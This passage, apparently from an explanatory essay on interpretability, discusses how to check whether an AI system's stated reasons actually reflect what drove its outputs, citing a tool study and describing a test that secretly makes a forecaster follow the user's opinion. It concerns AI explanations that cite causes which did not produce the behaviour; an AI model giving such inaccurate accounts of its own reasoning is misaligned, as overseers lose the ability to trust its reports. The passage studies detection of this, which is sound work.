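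An internal measurement may also agree with the explanation without confirming it. If a probe finds that the system's low-pressure unit was active, the system registered the pressure, but the unit may not have influenced the forecast. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, and none helped it predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour. But in an analysis of one tool's output, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

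The evaluator can switch off the pressure unit to see whether the forecast changes. This shows whether the unit mattered, but not whether the explanation depends on it or only happens to match it. To test this, she could alter the system so that its forecasts follow the user's opinion instead of the pressure, without telling it, and ask again for its reasons. If it still cites the pressure, its explanation doesn't depend on what determines its forecasts. If it names the user's opinion, and couldn't have worked this out from its own earlier output, she has good evidence that the explanation depends on what produced the forecast.
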